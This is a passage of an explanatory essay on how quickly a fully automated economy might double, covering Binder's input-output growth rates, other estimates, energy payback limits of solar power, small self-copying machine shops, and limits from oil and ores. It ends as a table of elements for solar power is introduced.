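### An economy of steel and machines

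An **input-output table** lists what each industry buys from every other. The entry for steel and cars, for example, gives the dollars of steel that go into each dollar's worth of cars. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. According to Binder, he used it in 1945 to predict how much steel the United States would need in 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. Companion tables list the machines and buildings each industry owns.

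Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines, with no human labour. In a year, one machine can either make 20 tonnes of steel or use 5 tonnes to build another machine. A tenth of the machines wear out each year. If there are 100 machines, 20 can make the 400 tonnes of steel that the other 80 need to build 80 new machines. Ten machines wear out, so the stock grows at a rate of 0.7 per year and doubles in about a year.

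Any other split gives slower growth. If 50 machines make steel, the other 50 can build only 50 new machines, which leaves 750 tonnes of steel unused and gives a growth rate of 0.4. If five machines make steel, there is only enough for 20 new machines, so most of the builders sit idle and the rate is 0.1. The **Von Neumann growth rate**, which is the fastest balanced rate at which an economy can expand if it reinvests all its output, is 0.7 in this example.

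Equations give the same answer and work for any number of industries. If the economy makes S tonnes of steel and M machines a year, all the steel goes into machines:

S = 5M

New machines have to cover both growth and wear. Steelmaking needs S/20 machines and machine-building needs M, so

M = (λ + 0.1)(S/20 + M)

Replacing S with 5M gives 1 = 1.25 × (λ + 0.1), so λ is 0.7. With more industries, the general form is

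x = Ax + Dx + λBx

where x is the list of every industry's output. A gives the inputs that each industry uses up, D gives the replacements for its worn-out capital, and B gives the capital it needs per unit of output. Only one mix of industries allows them all to grow at the same rate with nothing left over, and no other mix can sustain faster growth.

### What the American tables give

In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder solves these equations for 398 American industries, using 2017 tables. The capital comes to about $34 trillion, including roads, water systems and public power stations. If labour were free and factories kept their present hours, the growth rate would be 0.61 per year, a doubling time of 1.1 years. If factories ran around the clock, as in a wartime emergency, with realistic stops for maintenance, the rate would be 0.85. If every plant ran for all 168 hours of the week,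 the rate would be 1.38. Binder expects the growth rate of a robot economy to be between 0.85 and 1.38.

Including the robots and data centres that replace workers lowers the rate from 0.85 to 0.79. Binder assumes that a $30,000 robot body can replace about four full-time workers, because it hardly ever stops. Robots and automated office work also need computers. A server costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers if matching a person takes as much computation as a mid-range estimate for the human brain. At $70,000 a year per worker, the savings would cover the server's price in under three weeks. Robots and data centres would make up only about 2 percent of the fast-growing economy's output.

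The plausible range for the brain estimate spans a factor of 10,000. In the series, a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.46, which lengthens the doubling time from under 11 months to a year and a half. Binder nevertheless writes in a later essay that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

The next table adds Binder's other adjustments one at a time, with doubling times in brackets.

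| Adjustments, each added to those above | Around the clock, with maintenance stops | Every hour of the week |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 per year (10 months) | 1.38 per year (6 months) |
| Cost of robots and computers | 0.79 (11 months) | 1.26 (7 months) |
| Twice as much capital for mining and fuel | 0.70 (1 year) | 1.20 (7 months) |
| Construction lags | 0.59 (1.2 years) | 0.95 (9 months) |
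| Some output consumed | 0.32 (2.2 years) | 0.57 (1.2 years) |

If all output were reinvested, the economy would double in nine to about 14 months. At today's working hours, doubling would take about a year and a half, or three years if some output were consumed instead.

The mining and fuel adjustment allows for poorer ores and for replacing fossil fuels, but it looks too small for the latter. When Binder models an economy that gets all its energy from solar panels with four hours of battery storage, at projected 2030 prices, the rate is 0.45 before construction lags. With nuclear plants it is 0.50. Such an economy would take about a year and a half to double even if new capital started work immediately. Four hours of storage also isn't enough for a reliable supply, as a reader pointed out and Binder accepted in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

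The last row of the table uses a standard formula for how much people would choose to save:

growth rate = (λ − ρ) / η

Here λ is the growth rate with full reinvestment, ρ is how heavily people discount the future, and η is how much they dislike waiting for extra consumption. If ρ is small, people reinvest nearly everything when η is 1 and about half when η is 2. Binder cites a survey of over 200 economists whose average value for η was 1.35. Nobody has measured η in an economy that doubles every year, so the adjustment for consumption is among the least certain.

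In a later essay, Binder writes that an economy reinvesting half its output would double every 20 months. The series gives roughly the same doubling time before the adjustments for mining, fuel and construction lags, and slightly over two years after them.

The American result is not unusual among rich countries. Binder also calculates free-labour rates for 18 of them, using tables with only 45 industries. The rates range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, excluding Britain and Ireland, whose capital figures look unreliable. The American rate is 0.54, slightly lower than in the detailed tables, because combining industries hides some of the faster ones. Binder found no reliable data for China but expects a somewhat higher rate there, since Chinese industry uses more labour and less machinery.

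### Why the first doubling takes longer

These rates apply only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. Machinery makes up 17 percent of output in the fastest-growing mix, compared with about 1 percent in the United States today. Construction makes up nearly 20 percent instead of 5 percent, and basic metals nearly 7 percent instead of less than 1 percent. Most of today's economy serves consumers, and facilities such as hospitals and shoe factories can't build machine tools.

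Suppose the steel-and-machines economy has 1,000 machines, 800 of which must keep making consumer goods. The other 200, split between steel and machine-building in the best proportion, build 160 machines a year. But 100 machines wear out each year across the whole economy, so the total initially grows by only 60 a year, or 6 percent. If every additional machine goes into steel or machine-building, the economy takes 3.6 years to double. The second doubling takes 1.5 years and the third 1.2, because the 800 machines making consumer goods become a shrinking share of the total.

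Binder makes a similar calculation for the American economy, simplified to 71 industries. A planner chooses what each industry produces and invests, while total consumption stays at its present level. Output of machinery and metals doubles within months because both industries start small. Energy supply grows the slowest of the important industries because it is already large and takes a lot of capital to expand. Every other industry needs energy, so Binder uses energy supply as a rough measure of the size of the economy. The table gives the years until energy supply reaches each multiple of today's level, assuming new capital starts work at once.

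| Factory hours | 2 times | 4 times | 8 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| As today | 4.3 years | 6.2 years | 7.7 years |
| Around the clock | 2.4 years | 3.8 years | 4.9 years |

If factories run around the clock, new capital takes half a year to start producing, and the economy saves half its output, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If the economy saves only 30 percent and the lag is a year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Saving more than about 70 percent doesn't shorten the doubling time, because the industries that make capital goods can't absorb investment any faster.

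Scrapping or converting existing buildings and equipment would save a few months at most. People are still using most of them, and a house contains little that would help to build a factory.

A simpler model shows what might happen without a planner. Investors put a fraction f of GDP into a self-replicating sector, which also reinvests everything it makes. If v is the number of years of output that the economy's capital is worth, the new sector matches the old economy after

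t = ln(1 + vλ/f) / λ

years. Binder gets about five years if f is 13 percent, which is roughly what Americans now invest in buildings and equipment, and about 12 years if f is 0.1 percent. Cutting the investment by a factor of 130 delays the doubling by only seven years, because most of the growth comes from the sector's own reinvestment. A small group of investors could therefore start the process, provided they could buy everything the new sector needed until it could supply itself.

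All these models count years from the point when machines can do every job and investors are ready to pay for them. If factories run 24 hours a day, the planner has over 20 million robots by about the fourth year and hundreds of millions by the eighth. By comparison, companies shipped fewer than 20,000 humanoid robots in 2025.

### Better multipliers, slower copying

Binder used United States input-output tables, which go back to 1947, to calculate what the Von Neumann growth rate would have been in earlier decades if labour had been free. This rate has more than halved since 1947. Over the same 70 years, technology improving at 2 percent a year, the usual figure for rich countries, would have made each worker about four times as productive.

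Binder attributes this to companies installing more machinery to save labour. A steel mill in 1947 might have employed 50 people where a modern one employs five, but the older mill had less equipment per tonne of steel. The modern mill is better when workers are scarce, but a system that has to build its own equipment can copy the older one more quickly.

The cost of labour determines which mill is the better buy. At $70,000 each, the 45 extra workers in the old mill cost $3.15 million a year, so the owner could justify spending millions on machinery to replace them. On Binder's figures, a single payment of just under half a million dollars would buy about 11 robots and their share of a data centre, which could do the same work until they wore out. Spending much more than that on other labour-saving machinery would waste capital.

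In the steel-and-machines economy, too, a technology that makes workers more productive can slow growth once production is fully automated. Suppose a new design lets each person running the machines produce ten times as much but needs twice as much machinery for the same output. With a fixed workforce, output could rise tenfold. If robots later replaced the people, each machine would build only 0.4 machines a year, after allowing for steel, instead of 0.8. After wear, the growth rate would be 0.3 instead of 0.7, and the doubling time would be 2.3 years instead of one.

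Two other findings may be consistent with this, although they seem to point the other way. MacAskill and Moorhouse write in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that the capital stock has grown roughly in line with output since the Industrial Revolution, which would mean that capital per unit of output has hardly changed. But that ratio covers the whole economy, including houses and shops, while the Von Neumann rate depends mainly on machinery, metals and construction. Jones and Tonetti attribute most past productivity growth to improvements in capital, but each machine could have become better at its own tasks while industry as a whole needed more machinery, because machines took over so many tasks from people.

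The size of the fall is less certain than its direction. The tables for 1947 cover 192 industries, and Binder filled a gap in that year's capital data with figures from 1963. Many products have changed so much that comparing their cost across 70 years means little. If factories in 1947 ran their equipment for more hours a week, some of the apparent fall would be due to shorter working hours rather than changes in the machines.

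### Faster growth with existing methods

If labour-saving methods slow down copying, an automated economy could speed up by abandoning some of them. Binder considers several changes that need no new technology:

- Companies could do without offices, canteens, driver's cabs and personnel departments. With construction as fast as the quickest real projects, this alone gives a growth rate of 0.88.
- Ordinary plants could adopt the methods of the best ones. In a typical manufacturing industry, a plant at the 90th percentile gets about 50 percent more output from the same inputs than the average plant. Binder assumes that AI management could close about a third of the gap.
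- Factories could use cheaper equipment that wears out sooner.
- They could also use more robots and less specialised machinery.

Short-lived equipment would be wasteful today, but much less so in an economy that doubles every year. After ten years, there would be about a thousand machines for every one at the start, so there is little reason to build a machine to last for 30. In the steel-and-machines economy, a design that needed 20 percent less capital would raise the growth rate before wear from 0.8 to 1.0. Even if the machines wore out at 15 percent a year instead of 10, the growth rate after wear would rise from 0.7 to 0.85.

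Together, the four changes give a rate of 1.28 per year, or a doubling time of six and a half months. Binder then models an economy that uses the best methods from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 and 2017. Only 97 of the 398 industries make products similar enough to compare. The rate is 1.12 if the economy uses old methods only for goods that Binder can compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and has no facilities for people. Using all 97 industries, along with better management and short-lived equipment, gives 1.69 to 1.84.

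Binder's central estimate of the growth rate is between 1 and 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The lower rates are better supported. The higher rates depend on how much thinner or cheaper each type of equipment could be, and for the most ambitious case Binder took those limits from the engineering judgement of the AI model Claude, not from measurements. Binder also assumes that people consume nothing and leaves out the extra capital for mining and fuel. If only half of net output were reinvested, doubling would take about twice as long.

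### Other ways to estimate the speed

Forethought starts with American manufacturers, which in 2022 used $5.4 trillion of physical capital to add $2.6 trillion of value to their materials. At that pace, they could produce the equivalent of their own capital in about two years. Paying for labour would slow this down, but running factories day and night would probably more than compensate. Forethought also expects good AI management to shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, and concludes that the stock of robots and other machines might initially double in a year or less.

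This calculation covers only the capital in manufacturing. New factories also need mines, roads and power stations, and power stations need far more capital than factories for each dollar of output. The input-output tables include all of these. The estimates aren't fully independent, because Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with the idea of comparing factories with what they produce.

Forethought's second method estimates how soon a robot could pay for itself. American manual workers earn about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a $100,000 robot would repay its cost in five months. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly calculate that a robot working five times the hours of a $50,000 employee would earn $250,000 a year, less about $25,000 for electricity, repairs and other costs. They conclude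 that it would return about 200 percent a year.

A robot can pay for itself long before it could build another, because its price includes only a small part of the cost of the factory that made it. If a factory lasts ten years, each year's robots have to cover about a tenth of its cost. But if the number of robots doubles every year, new factories have to pay for themselves in about a year, so the factory cost per robot rises tenfold. Forethought therefore lengthens its estimate to between one and two years, then shortens it to about a year because AI would also replace the human labour used to make robots. It gives this method less weight than the first and concludes that early doubling times would probably be "on the order of a few years".

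Both payback calculations also value robots' work at today's wages. The first thousand robots might earn that much, but a billion would compete with one another and drive wages down. A high initial return would attract investors to robots, but it is weak evidence of how fast a largely robotic economy could grow.

In another example from MacAskill and Moorhouse, automated factories could double their number in two years if all of them built new factories. If only three-quarters did, the total would grow by 75 percent every two years and double in about two and a half years.

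Hanson's estimate in *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion* is much shorter. He argues that the economy might double every month or so if factories could also make substitutes for workers, since they can already double physical capital in weeks or months.

Hanson gets the same speed from past growth rates. By his estimates, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years when people foraged, every 1,000 years when they farmed and every 15 years in the industrial era. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 at the first change and 67 at the second. Another jump within that range would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months.

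Two past jumps are very weak evidence for the size of a third. Hanson's figure for factories probably also leaves out much of what they depend on. A machine shop might produce machines worth as much as itself in a few weeks if others supply the steel, power and buildings. Binder's equations include the time needed to expand those supplies, which is the most likely reason for the tenfold difference between the two estimates.

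| Estimate | Doubling time | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Binder, present methods, everything reinvested | 9 months to 1.2 years | Assumes the right mix of industries |
| Binder, present methods, some output consumed | 1.2 to 2.2 years | Depends on how much people save |
| Binder, first doubling of energy supply from today | About 4 years | A planner directs all investment |
| Binder, best existing or older methods | 4 to 8 months | Leaves out consumption and extra mining and fuel costs |
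| Forethought, value of factories | About 1 year | Leaves out mines and power stations |
| MacAskill and Moorhouse, factory example | 2.5 years | Assumes factories can double in two years |
| Hanson | About a month | Probably leaves out much of the supply chain |

Binder's estimates are the best supported because they cover the whole chain from ore to finished machine. For an economy starting from today's industries, the most relevant figures are about four years for the first doubling and about two for the next. Faster doubling would require a different mix of industries or different methods, which could only come later.

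### Weak points in the calculation

The tables are in dollars, but a change in prices need not change the growth rate. If the price of steel doubled, each machine would contain twice as many dollars' worth of steel, but making a dollar's worth of steel would take half as much machinery, so the two changes would cancel out.

The broad categories are a bigger weakness. The tables list 398 industries, but the data on how much capital they use cover only about 70 groups. Chip plants therefore count as needing no more capital per dollar of output than the average electronics maker, even though they are among the most expensive factories in the world. Binder also treats the United States as a closed economy, which assumes that Americans could make the goods they now import by similar methods and at similar cost.

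Readers of the series suggested that chips could be a bottleneck. Binder replied that chips would be only a small part of the capital required, and that more investment could make up for long delays. One reader doubted that money could expand such a complex industry so quickly, and thought a chip shortage might appear at the first doubling or the fourth. Binder hadn't examined the question in detail and accepted that grouping chips with other capital might hide a problem.

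The disagreement applies to more than chips. In an input-output model, doubling an industry's inputs always doubles its output. But a real industry might depend on a single supplier of a specialised machine, and that supplier might take years to expand at any price. If chips ran short, the rest of the economy could keep growing only by using fewer of them.

Binder's first estimate is cautious in assuming fixed production methods, because a real economy would switch to cheaper ones. But the transition model is optimistic about investment, since its planner knows which industries will be needed and never builds too much of anything. Real investors would bid against one another for scarce machine tools, and some would back the wrong projects. Binder expects prices of physical goods to rise at first for this reason. The simpler model with 0.1 percent of GDP suggests that such mistakes would delay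 growth by years but wouldn't prevent it.

Regulation could slow growth. According to Forethought's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, the page for a podcast interview with Binder, the economy could still double roughly every year under heavy regulation. The tables include what American companies spent on complying with regulations in 2017, but not the effect of refusing permission for new mines, power lines or factories. The faster estimates also assume that permits take no time. Binder argues that if one place blocked construction, investors would build elsewhere. That would protect global growth, but not necessarily growth in the United States, whose industries the model describes.

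All the estimates also assume full automation, and Binder's tables don't show whether robots will be able to do jobs such as repairing a blast furnace or wiring a power station. If all production is automated, the case for much faster growth is strong. Trammell and Korinek describe a sharp rise in the growth rate as a robust result of growth theory, and Binder's tables give estimates of its size.

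Vasco Grilo makes this objection in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a post that shares the interview. In Grilo's view, Binder shows that an industrial explosion is possible but says "very little about its likelihood". This is right, and it is close to Binder's own account of the series, which is that economists who predict slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen. Binder writes that this prediction may be correct but is a claim about technology. The calculated doubling time would be the same whether full automation arrived in 2030, in 2050 or never.

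## Energy and machine size as limits on speed

Binder's estimates of four months to two years per doubling are based on production methods that companies already know. Better technology could shorten the doubling time, but every new machine takes energy to make, and a larger economy needs a larger power supply. The **energy payback time** of a power source is how long it takes to deliver as much energy as went into making it.

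Suppose a solar panel takes 100 megajoules (MJ) of energy to make, or about 28 kilowatt-hours, and yields 10 MJ a day. It produces the energy used to make it in ten days, which is its energy payback time. A million of these panels produce enough energy each day to make 100,000 more, so their number can grow by at most 10 percent a day and needs at least about a week to double. In general, the growth rate can't exceed 1 divided by the payback time, so the doubling time is at least 0.693 times the payback time. If half the electricity went to other uses, such as running robots and heating homes, doubling would take at least about two weeks.

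An economy can grow faster than its power supply for a while by wasting less energy or burning stored fuel. Once those options run out, twice as many machines need twice as much power, even if every other input is free.

### Why solar power is slow to copy

*Photovoltaics Report* (Philipps and Warmuth, 2026) finds that today's solar panels take about a year to generate the energy used to make them, depending on the location. pv magazine's *India offers fastest energy payback for rooftop PV* (2021) gives a range from 0.44 years in India to 1.42 in Canada. Recovering that energy in one year would let solar power double every eight months. The solar market is growing by only about 27 percent a year, so something other than energy must be limiting its growth.

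The usual calculation somewhat understates the energy payback time of solar panels for a factory that runs on them. It counts each unit of electricity as the larger amount of fuel energy that a power station would have used to generate it, but the factory gets only the electricity.

In June 2026 Binder used the American input-output tables to calculate a payback time for each industry. This is how long an industry's capital takes to produce enough of the industry's own output to replace itself, including output that returns to it indirectly, such as the steel in the machines that steel mills buy. Assuming robots do the work and factories run around the clock, the payback time is about 18 days for steel mills and 29 days for machine-tool makers. For electric power it is 30 days with today's mix of power stations, but nearly 1.6 years if solar panels supply all of it and electricity replaces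 fossil fuels throughout the economy.

That limits the growth rate to 0.64 per year. For the whole solar-powered economy, Binder gets 0.48, which means doubling in about 17 months. With today's fuels the rate is 1.15, which means doubling in about seven months. Coal and gas allow faster growth because their energy is already stored, but their emissions would become enormous long before the reserves ran out.

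If energy were free, the 1.15 would rise only to about 1.5, because machine tools, steel and other capital goods would then limit the speed of growth. The economy grows far more slowly than would be expected from the payback times of individual industries, because each industry also has to wait for equipment from all the others.

### A solar panel as thin as plastic mulch

Most of the material in a modern solar panel is there to protect it for decades. In an economy that doubles every few weeks, a panel needs to last only long enough to help build many more. Binder therefore designed a power system to last one year and use as little material as possible, assuming decades of engineering progress.

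The panel is a plastic film that machines would roll out over the ground and staple down. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre, slightly more than office paper. It contains two layers, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick, of perovskite, a family of crystals that absorb light strongly. The upper layer captures visible light and the lower one infrared.

A square metre of film takes about 4.1 MJ to make. In a sunny place it would deliver 40 watts, averaged over day and night, so it would generate that much energy in about 28 hours. Local cables and voltage converters raise this time to 1.7 days.

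Storage and long-distance transmission take much more energy to build. Batteries take a lot of energy to make because the chemical bonds that limit how much energy a material can store also determine how much is needed to produce it. Binder avoids this problem by using iron-air batteries, which turn iron ore into iron when they charge and let it rust when they discharge. The ore needs very little processing, but these batteries return only about 55 percent of the electricity put into them. Lithium-ion batteries return 85 to 90 percent but need about ten times as much material for the same storage.

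The power lines are bare aluminium on steel towers. The table gives the payback time for the whole system at several distances.

| Distance to the user | Without storage | With storage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.7 days | 4.3 days |
| 100 km | 2.7 days | 4.8 days |
| 1,000 km | 12.3 days | 10.4 days |
| 3,000 km | 43 days | 28 days |

Storage shortens the payback time over long distances because it lets a line carry power steadily. Without storage, the line carries nothing at night and peaks at noon. Because losses rise with the square of the current, a line without storage needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium as one with storage to deliver the same average power with the same losses.

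### Adding the factories and the delays

The payback time of 10.4 days leaves out the energy used to build the factories. Binder's example is an aluminium smelting cell, which takes about 2.6 million MJ to build. The aluminium it makes in a year takes about 62 million MJ, so the cell has to run for 16 days before as much energy has gone into the metal as into the cell.

Those 16 days hardly matter over a smelter's normal working life. But in an economy growing by 10 percent a day, the average smelter is only ten days old, so building it took more energy than it has used for smelting.

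Binder adds up the same cost for 36 processes, from copper refining to battery assembly. If T is the full payback time in days, which is also the average age of a factory at the fastest possible growth rate, then

T = 10.4 + 154/T

The second term is the energy needed to build the factories, which rises as T gets shorter because each factory has had less time to produce anything. Solving for T gives about 18.7 days, so the power system could double every 13 days.

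Delays lengthen the doubling time to 16 days. Copper takes about a week to refine, and a solar field that workers finish at sunset produces no power until morning. Binder allows two to three weeks to build most factories, and up to five for smelters and kilns, which crack if they heat up too fast. If the factories needed as much equipment as today's do, the doubling time would be 32 days, not counting delays.

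### What exists and what is only a design

The one-year payback of ordinary panels comes from studies of real products, but the 10-day payback and 16-day doubling time come from a design that nobody has built. Binder had help from the AI model Claude, which also estimated the size of each factory and how long it would take to build.

Some of the parts exist in laboratories. Stacked perovskite cells have reached 28 percent efficiency. Binder assumes 25 percent for a complete panel, the top of the range he expects after losses. Philipps and Warmuth report just under 25 percent for the best commercial silicon panels. Using less material is also an established way to shorten payback. Silicon cells needed about 16 grams of silicon per watt of peak output in 2004 and about 2 grams in 2024, according to an earlier edition of Fraunhofer ISE's *Photovoltaics Report*.

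Researchers have tested the batteries' iron-based catalyst for only hundreds of hours, but the design requires it to last a year. Growth would slow greatly if the catalyst failed after three weeks but hardly at all if it lasted six months, because the power system would have doubled about 11 times by then.

The construction times look like the weakest assumption. With the half-year lag that Binder uses for today's economy, the doubling time would rise from 13 days to about ten weeks, even if every other part of the design worked.

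The 16-day limit also applies only to the power system. The economy would still need robots, vehicles and computer chips, which have longer supply chains, and Binder thinks these could well be slower to copy. If other industries kept their present methods, the economy could double only about every five and a half months, even with free energy.

### The least energy that materials need

Better smelters and chemical plants could reduce the payback time further, but only to a point. Iron ore is mostly iron bound to oxygen, and separating the two takes at least as much useful energy as rusting could release. Chemists can calculate a similar minimum for making any material from its raw ingredients. These minimums follow from the second law of thermodynamics, so no technology can get below them.

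The minimum energy needed to make steel is about 6.6 MJ per kilogram, and producers now use about 13. The minimum for aluminium is 29 MJ per kilogram and typical use is 76, but the 76 includes fuel energy that power stations lose as heat. The best plants for both metals use no more than about twice the minimum, and decades of engineering have barely improved on this.

Other materials are much further from their limits. Copper ore often contains sulphur, which gives off so much energy as it oxidises that the theoretical minimum energy for making copper is below zero. In practice, making copper takes about 37 MJ per kilogram, partly because miners have to crush and process around 200 tonnes of rock for each tonne of metal.

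If making every material in Binder's design took only the theoretical minimum energy, the payback time at 1,000 km would fall from 10.4 days to 3.4, before counting factories and delays. Real plants would use more than the minimum. Approaching it usually takes more elaborate equipment, such as extra stages to recover heat, and a self-copying economy has to build that equipment too.

### Why smaller machines copy themselves faster

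The time a machine needs to make its own weight in parts also depends on its size. If an engineer makes a lathe five times smaller in every dimension and its cutting tool moves at the same speed, each cut is a fifth as long and takes a fifth of the time. The parts weigh 125 times less, but so does the lathe, so it can make its own weight in parts five times as fast.

This is the reasoning behind the Autofac, Carl Feynman's machine shop in a box. An ordinary machine shop weighs about 6,250 kilograms, as much as 125 Autofacs. On Feynman's figures, robots could copy the full-size shop in about half a year, while copying an Autofac would take about five weeks. After one year, one shop would become four, while the same weight of Autofacs would multiply about a thousandfold.

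Tiny machines make tiny products, but Feynman points out that they can also build slightly larger machines, which can build even larger ones. Because copying takes longer at larger sizes, the fastest plan is to do nearly all the copying at the smallest size and scale up at the end.

By the same logic, machines 50 times smaller than normal would copy themselves in days, but not every process speeds up in this way:

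- Small furnaces have more surface for their volume, so they lose heat faster.
- Electric motors have to be larger in proportion to the machine they drive.
- Concrete doesn't harden sooner because the machine that poured it is small.

Feynman chose a factor of five after considering such problems, but this is an engineer's judgement, not a calculated optimum.

Small machines also need more power for their weight, because they process material faster. The Autofac draws three kilowatts, or 60 watts per kilogram. To double every five weeks, a colony would need a power source that takes no more than about 50 days to generate as much energy as was used to build it, even if the colony used all its electricity to build more of that source. With today's solar panels, the colony would soon double no faster than every eight months. Feynman's five-week doubling time therefore depends on something like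 Binder's thin panels.

A wind turbine's power rises with roughly the 2.4th power of its height. Power is proportional to the area the blades sweep, which rises with the square of height, and to the cube of wind speed, which rises with only about the seventh root of height. Feynman planned to use large turbines because he believed that power rises with the fifth power of height, which is too optimistic. A turbine that keeps its proportions gets heavier with the cube of its height, so a taller one would produce less power per tonne and probably take longer to generate the energy used to make it.

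### What living things show

Organisms copy themselves much faster than any factory could with present methods.

| Organism | Doubling time in good conditions | What it lives on |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a bacterium | Under 10 minutes | Nutrient broth |
| Fastest microalgae | About two hours | Light, water, carbon dioxide, minerals |
| Duckweed, a floating plant | Under two days | Light, water, carbon dioxide, minerals |
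| Fruit flies | One day to a week | Yeast and rotting fruit |
| Rats | About six weeks | Grain and other food |

The figures for bacteria and duckweed come from *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, which gives a figure of under a week for fruit flies. The figure for rats comes from Forethought, which calculates about a day for fruit flies, given that they mature in a week and a female can lay up to 100 eggs a day.

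80,000 Hours' *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI* suggests that a few months could be a conservative estimate of how long a machine economy would take to copy all its components, since some complex organisms can replicate in days.

But flies and rats eat sugars, fats and amino acids that other organisms have already made, so they resemble a factory that receives most of its parts ready-made. Duckweed is better evidence because it builds itself from simple ingredients using sunlight. To double in two days, it must recover the energy used to build it in less than three days, which suggests that Binder's 10-day energy payback time for a solar power system is at least physically plausible.

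Fast growth in nature also rarely lasts. A bacterium that kept doubling every ten minutes would have descendants heavier than the Earth within a day. Its measured doubling time applies only while it has plenty of food and room. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that predators, disease and scarce food, which normally limit the growth of organisms, would matter much less to an automated economy, though planning rules and property rights might slow it instead.

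Forethought treats doubling in days or weeks as an upper bound on how fast robots could multiply. Some organisms double this quickly, so the speed is possible for some replicators, but it is unclear whether any that could build a steel mill could match it. Organisms also can't establish an upper bound, because evolution may not have found the fastest possible design.

Forethought also extrapolates from falling production costs to the doubling time robots might reach before they run out of energy on Earth. Its cautious case gives a few days, its middle case a few hours and its most aggressive case less than a second. Anything like Binder's solar power system could not double in less than a second, because even if every material were made with the theoretical minimum of energy, the film alone would need nearly nine hours at average output to generate the energy used to make it.

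### From organisms to molecular manufacturing

Algae could not replace an industrial economy no matter how fast they grew. They don't supply electricity, carry power over long distances or form strong, lasting structures such as bridges and machine frames. Fruit flies have brains and limbs, but they are weak, and nobody can program them to do arbitrary tasks.

To be useful to industry, a fast replicator would have to stop copying itself when its owners wanted something else. Forethought suggests that it might switch to building increasingly complex machines by instinct or on instructions from an AI system. The replicator would also have to work with metals, semiconductors and other materials that organisms rarely use in bulk.

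Molecular manufacturing, also called atomically precise manufacturing, is a proposed technology that might do this. It would build objects by guiding reactive molecules into place, so that every atom is where the designer wants it. Cells already do something similar when they assemble proteins, which shows that some forms of it are possible. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes the eventual goal as a 3D printer for almost any stable arrangement of atoms, and suggests that engineers might reach it by gradually redesigning the machinery of cells.

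Nobody has built such a printer, and Binder's design doesn't rely on one. The same limits on storing and transmitting power would still apply, because the printer's batteries would depend on the same chemical bonds and its cables on the same metals. Binder therefore expects an economy using such printers to still take weeks to double if it stored power overnight and sent it across a continent. If each machine could do all its work where it collected sunlight, the thickness of the solar panels would become the main limit, and Binder can't rule out an energy supply that doubled every few days.

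## How many doublings matter and sunlight allow, on Earth and beyond

Faster copying would bring an economy to the limits of matter and sunlight sooner, but it wouldn't change how many times the economy could double before reaching them. According to the Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026), the world's energy supply passed 600 exajoules in 2025, an average of about 19 terawatts (TW), or 19 trillion watts. If a source could supply 1,000 times as much, power use could double about ten times before reaching that limit. A source twice as large would allow only one more doubling.

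The table shows the number of doublings from today's power use. If an economy doubled once a year, the number of years would equal the number of doublings. The last column is based instead on energy use continuing to grow by 1.7 percent a year, as it did in 2025.

| Limit | Multiple of today's power use | Doublings | Years at 1.7 percent growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste heat warms Earth about as much as doubled carbon dioxide | 100 | 6.6 | 270 |
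| Thin solar panels cover all land | 320 | 8.3 | 340 |
| All the sunlight that reaches Earth | 9,100 | 13 | 540 |
| The Sun's whole output | 20 trillion | 44 | 1,800 |

Anything that starts small can double more times than total power use can before reaching the same limit. The world's 5 million industrial robots would need about 5 gigawatts if each drew one kilowatt, the figure that *The AI Industrial Explosion* uses for its robots. Their number could double about 20 times before they needed all the power that solar panels covering all the world's land could supply.

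The number of doublings that energy supply allows limits how much growth could speed up. Forethought expects the growth rate of robots to double after every one to five doublings in their number. If it took three, energy supply would allow a hundredfold speed-up over 20 doublings, but less than a sevenfold one over the eight doublings available to total power use.

### Oil and ores

Oil would run short first. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels and could recover roughly another 1,500 billion. Binder estimates that about 500 billion barrels went into making the buildings, machines and other capital now in use. Quadrupling the economy would mean adding three times today's capital, which would take another 1,500 billion barrels, roughly all the oil that is still recoverable.

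This is why *The AI Industrial Explosion* warns that quadrupling the economy would use up most of the oil. An appendix to the series also counts the oil that people would burn for transport and other purposes during construction. A single doubling then takes 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, which doesn't leave enough for a second.

Natural gas could last for about three doublings, since people have used only 16 percent of it. Coal could last for many more, but its emissions would force an economy that kept doubling to switch to solar or nuclear power early.

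Metals are different because most of them stay in use. Nearly all the copper ever mined is still in buildings, machines and cables, so doubling the capital stock means mining about as much copper as people have mined so far. The average grade of copper ore has fallen from about 2 percent in 1900 to about 0.5 percent. Each time the grade halves, miners must process twice as much rock to get the same amount of metal.

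Binder estimates that mining copper for an economy twice today's size would take 1.4 times as much equipment per tonne. At ten times today's size it would take 3.3 times as much, and the ore would contain only about 0.15 percent copper. Below about 0.1 percent, copper no longer forms separate grains that a mill can sort out. Its atoms are instead bound within ordinary rock, and extracting them would take an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Copper would therefore take gradually more equipment to mine for a little over three doublings of the economy, and then might become almost unobtainable.

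Aluminium can replace copper in most wiring. An aluminium cable needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current but weighs half as much. Aluminium makes up about 8 percent of the Earth's crust, and iron is also plentiful. Even the poorest iron ores that companies mine have about half the iron content of the best.

Metal mining is such a small part of the economy that growth barely slows even if mining needs far more equipment. In Binder's model, a tenfold rise in the equipment needed to mine copper, nickel, lead and zinc lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.77 per year. The same rise for oil and gas lowers it to 0.41.

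### Elements for solar power

A solar economy needs some elements that today's economy hardly uses. Binder calculated the amounts for the thin-film panels, iron-air batteries and power lines of the fast-copying power system. The table gives them in millions of tonnes. The last column divides known reserves by the amount needed per terawatt.

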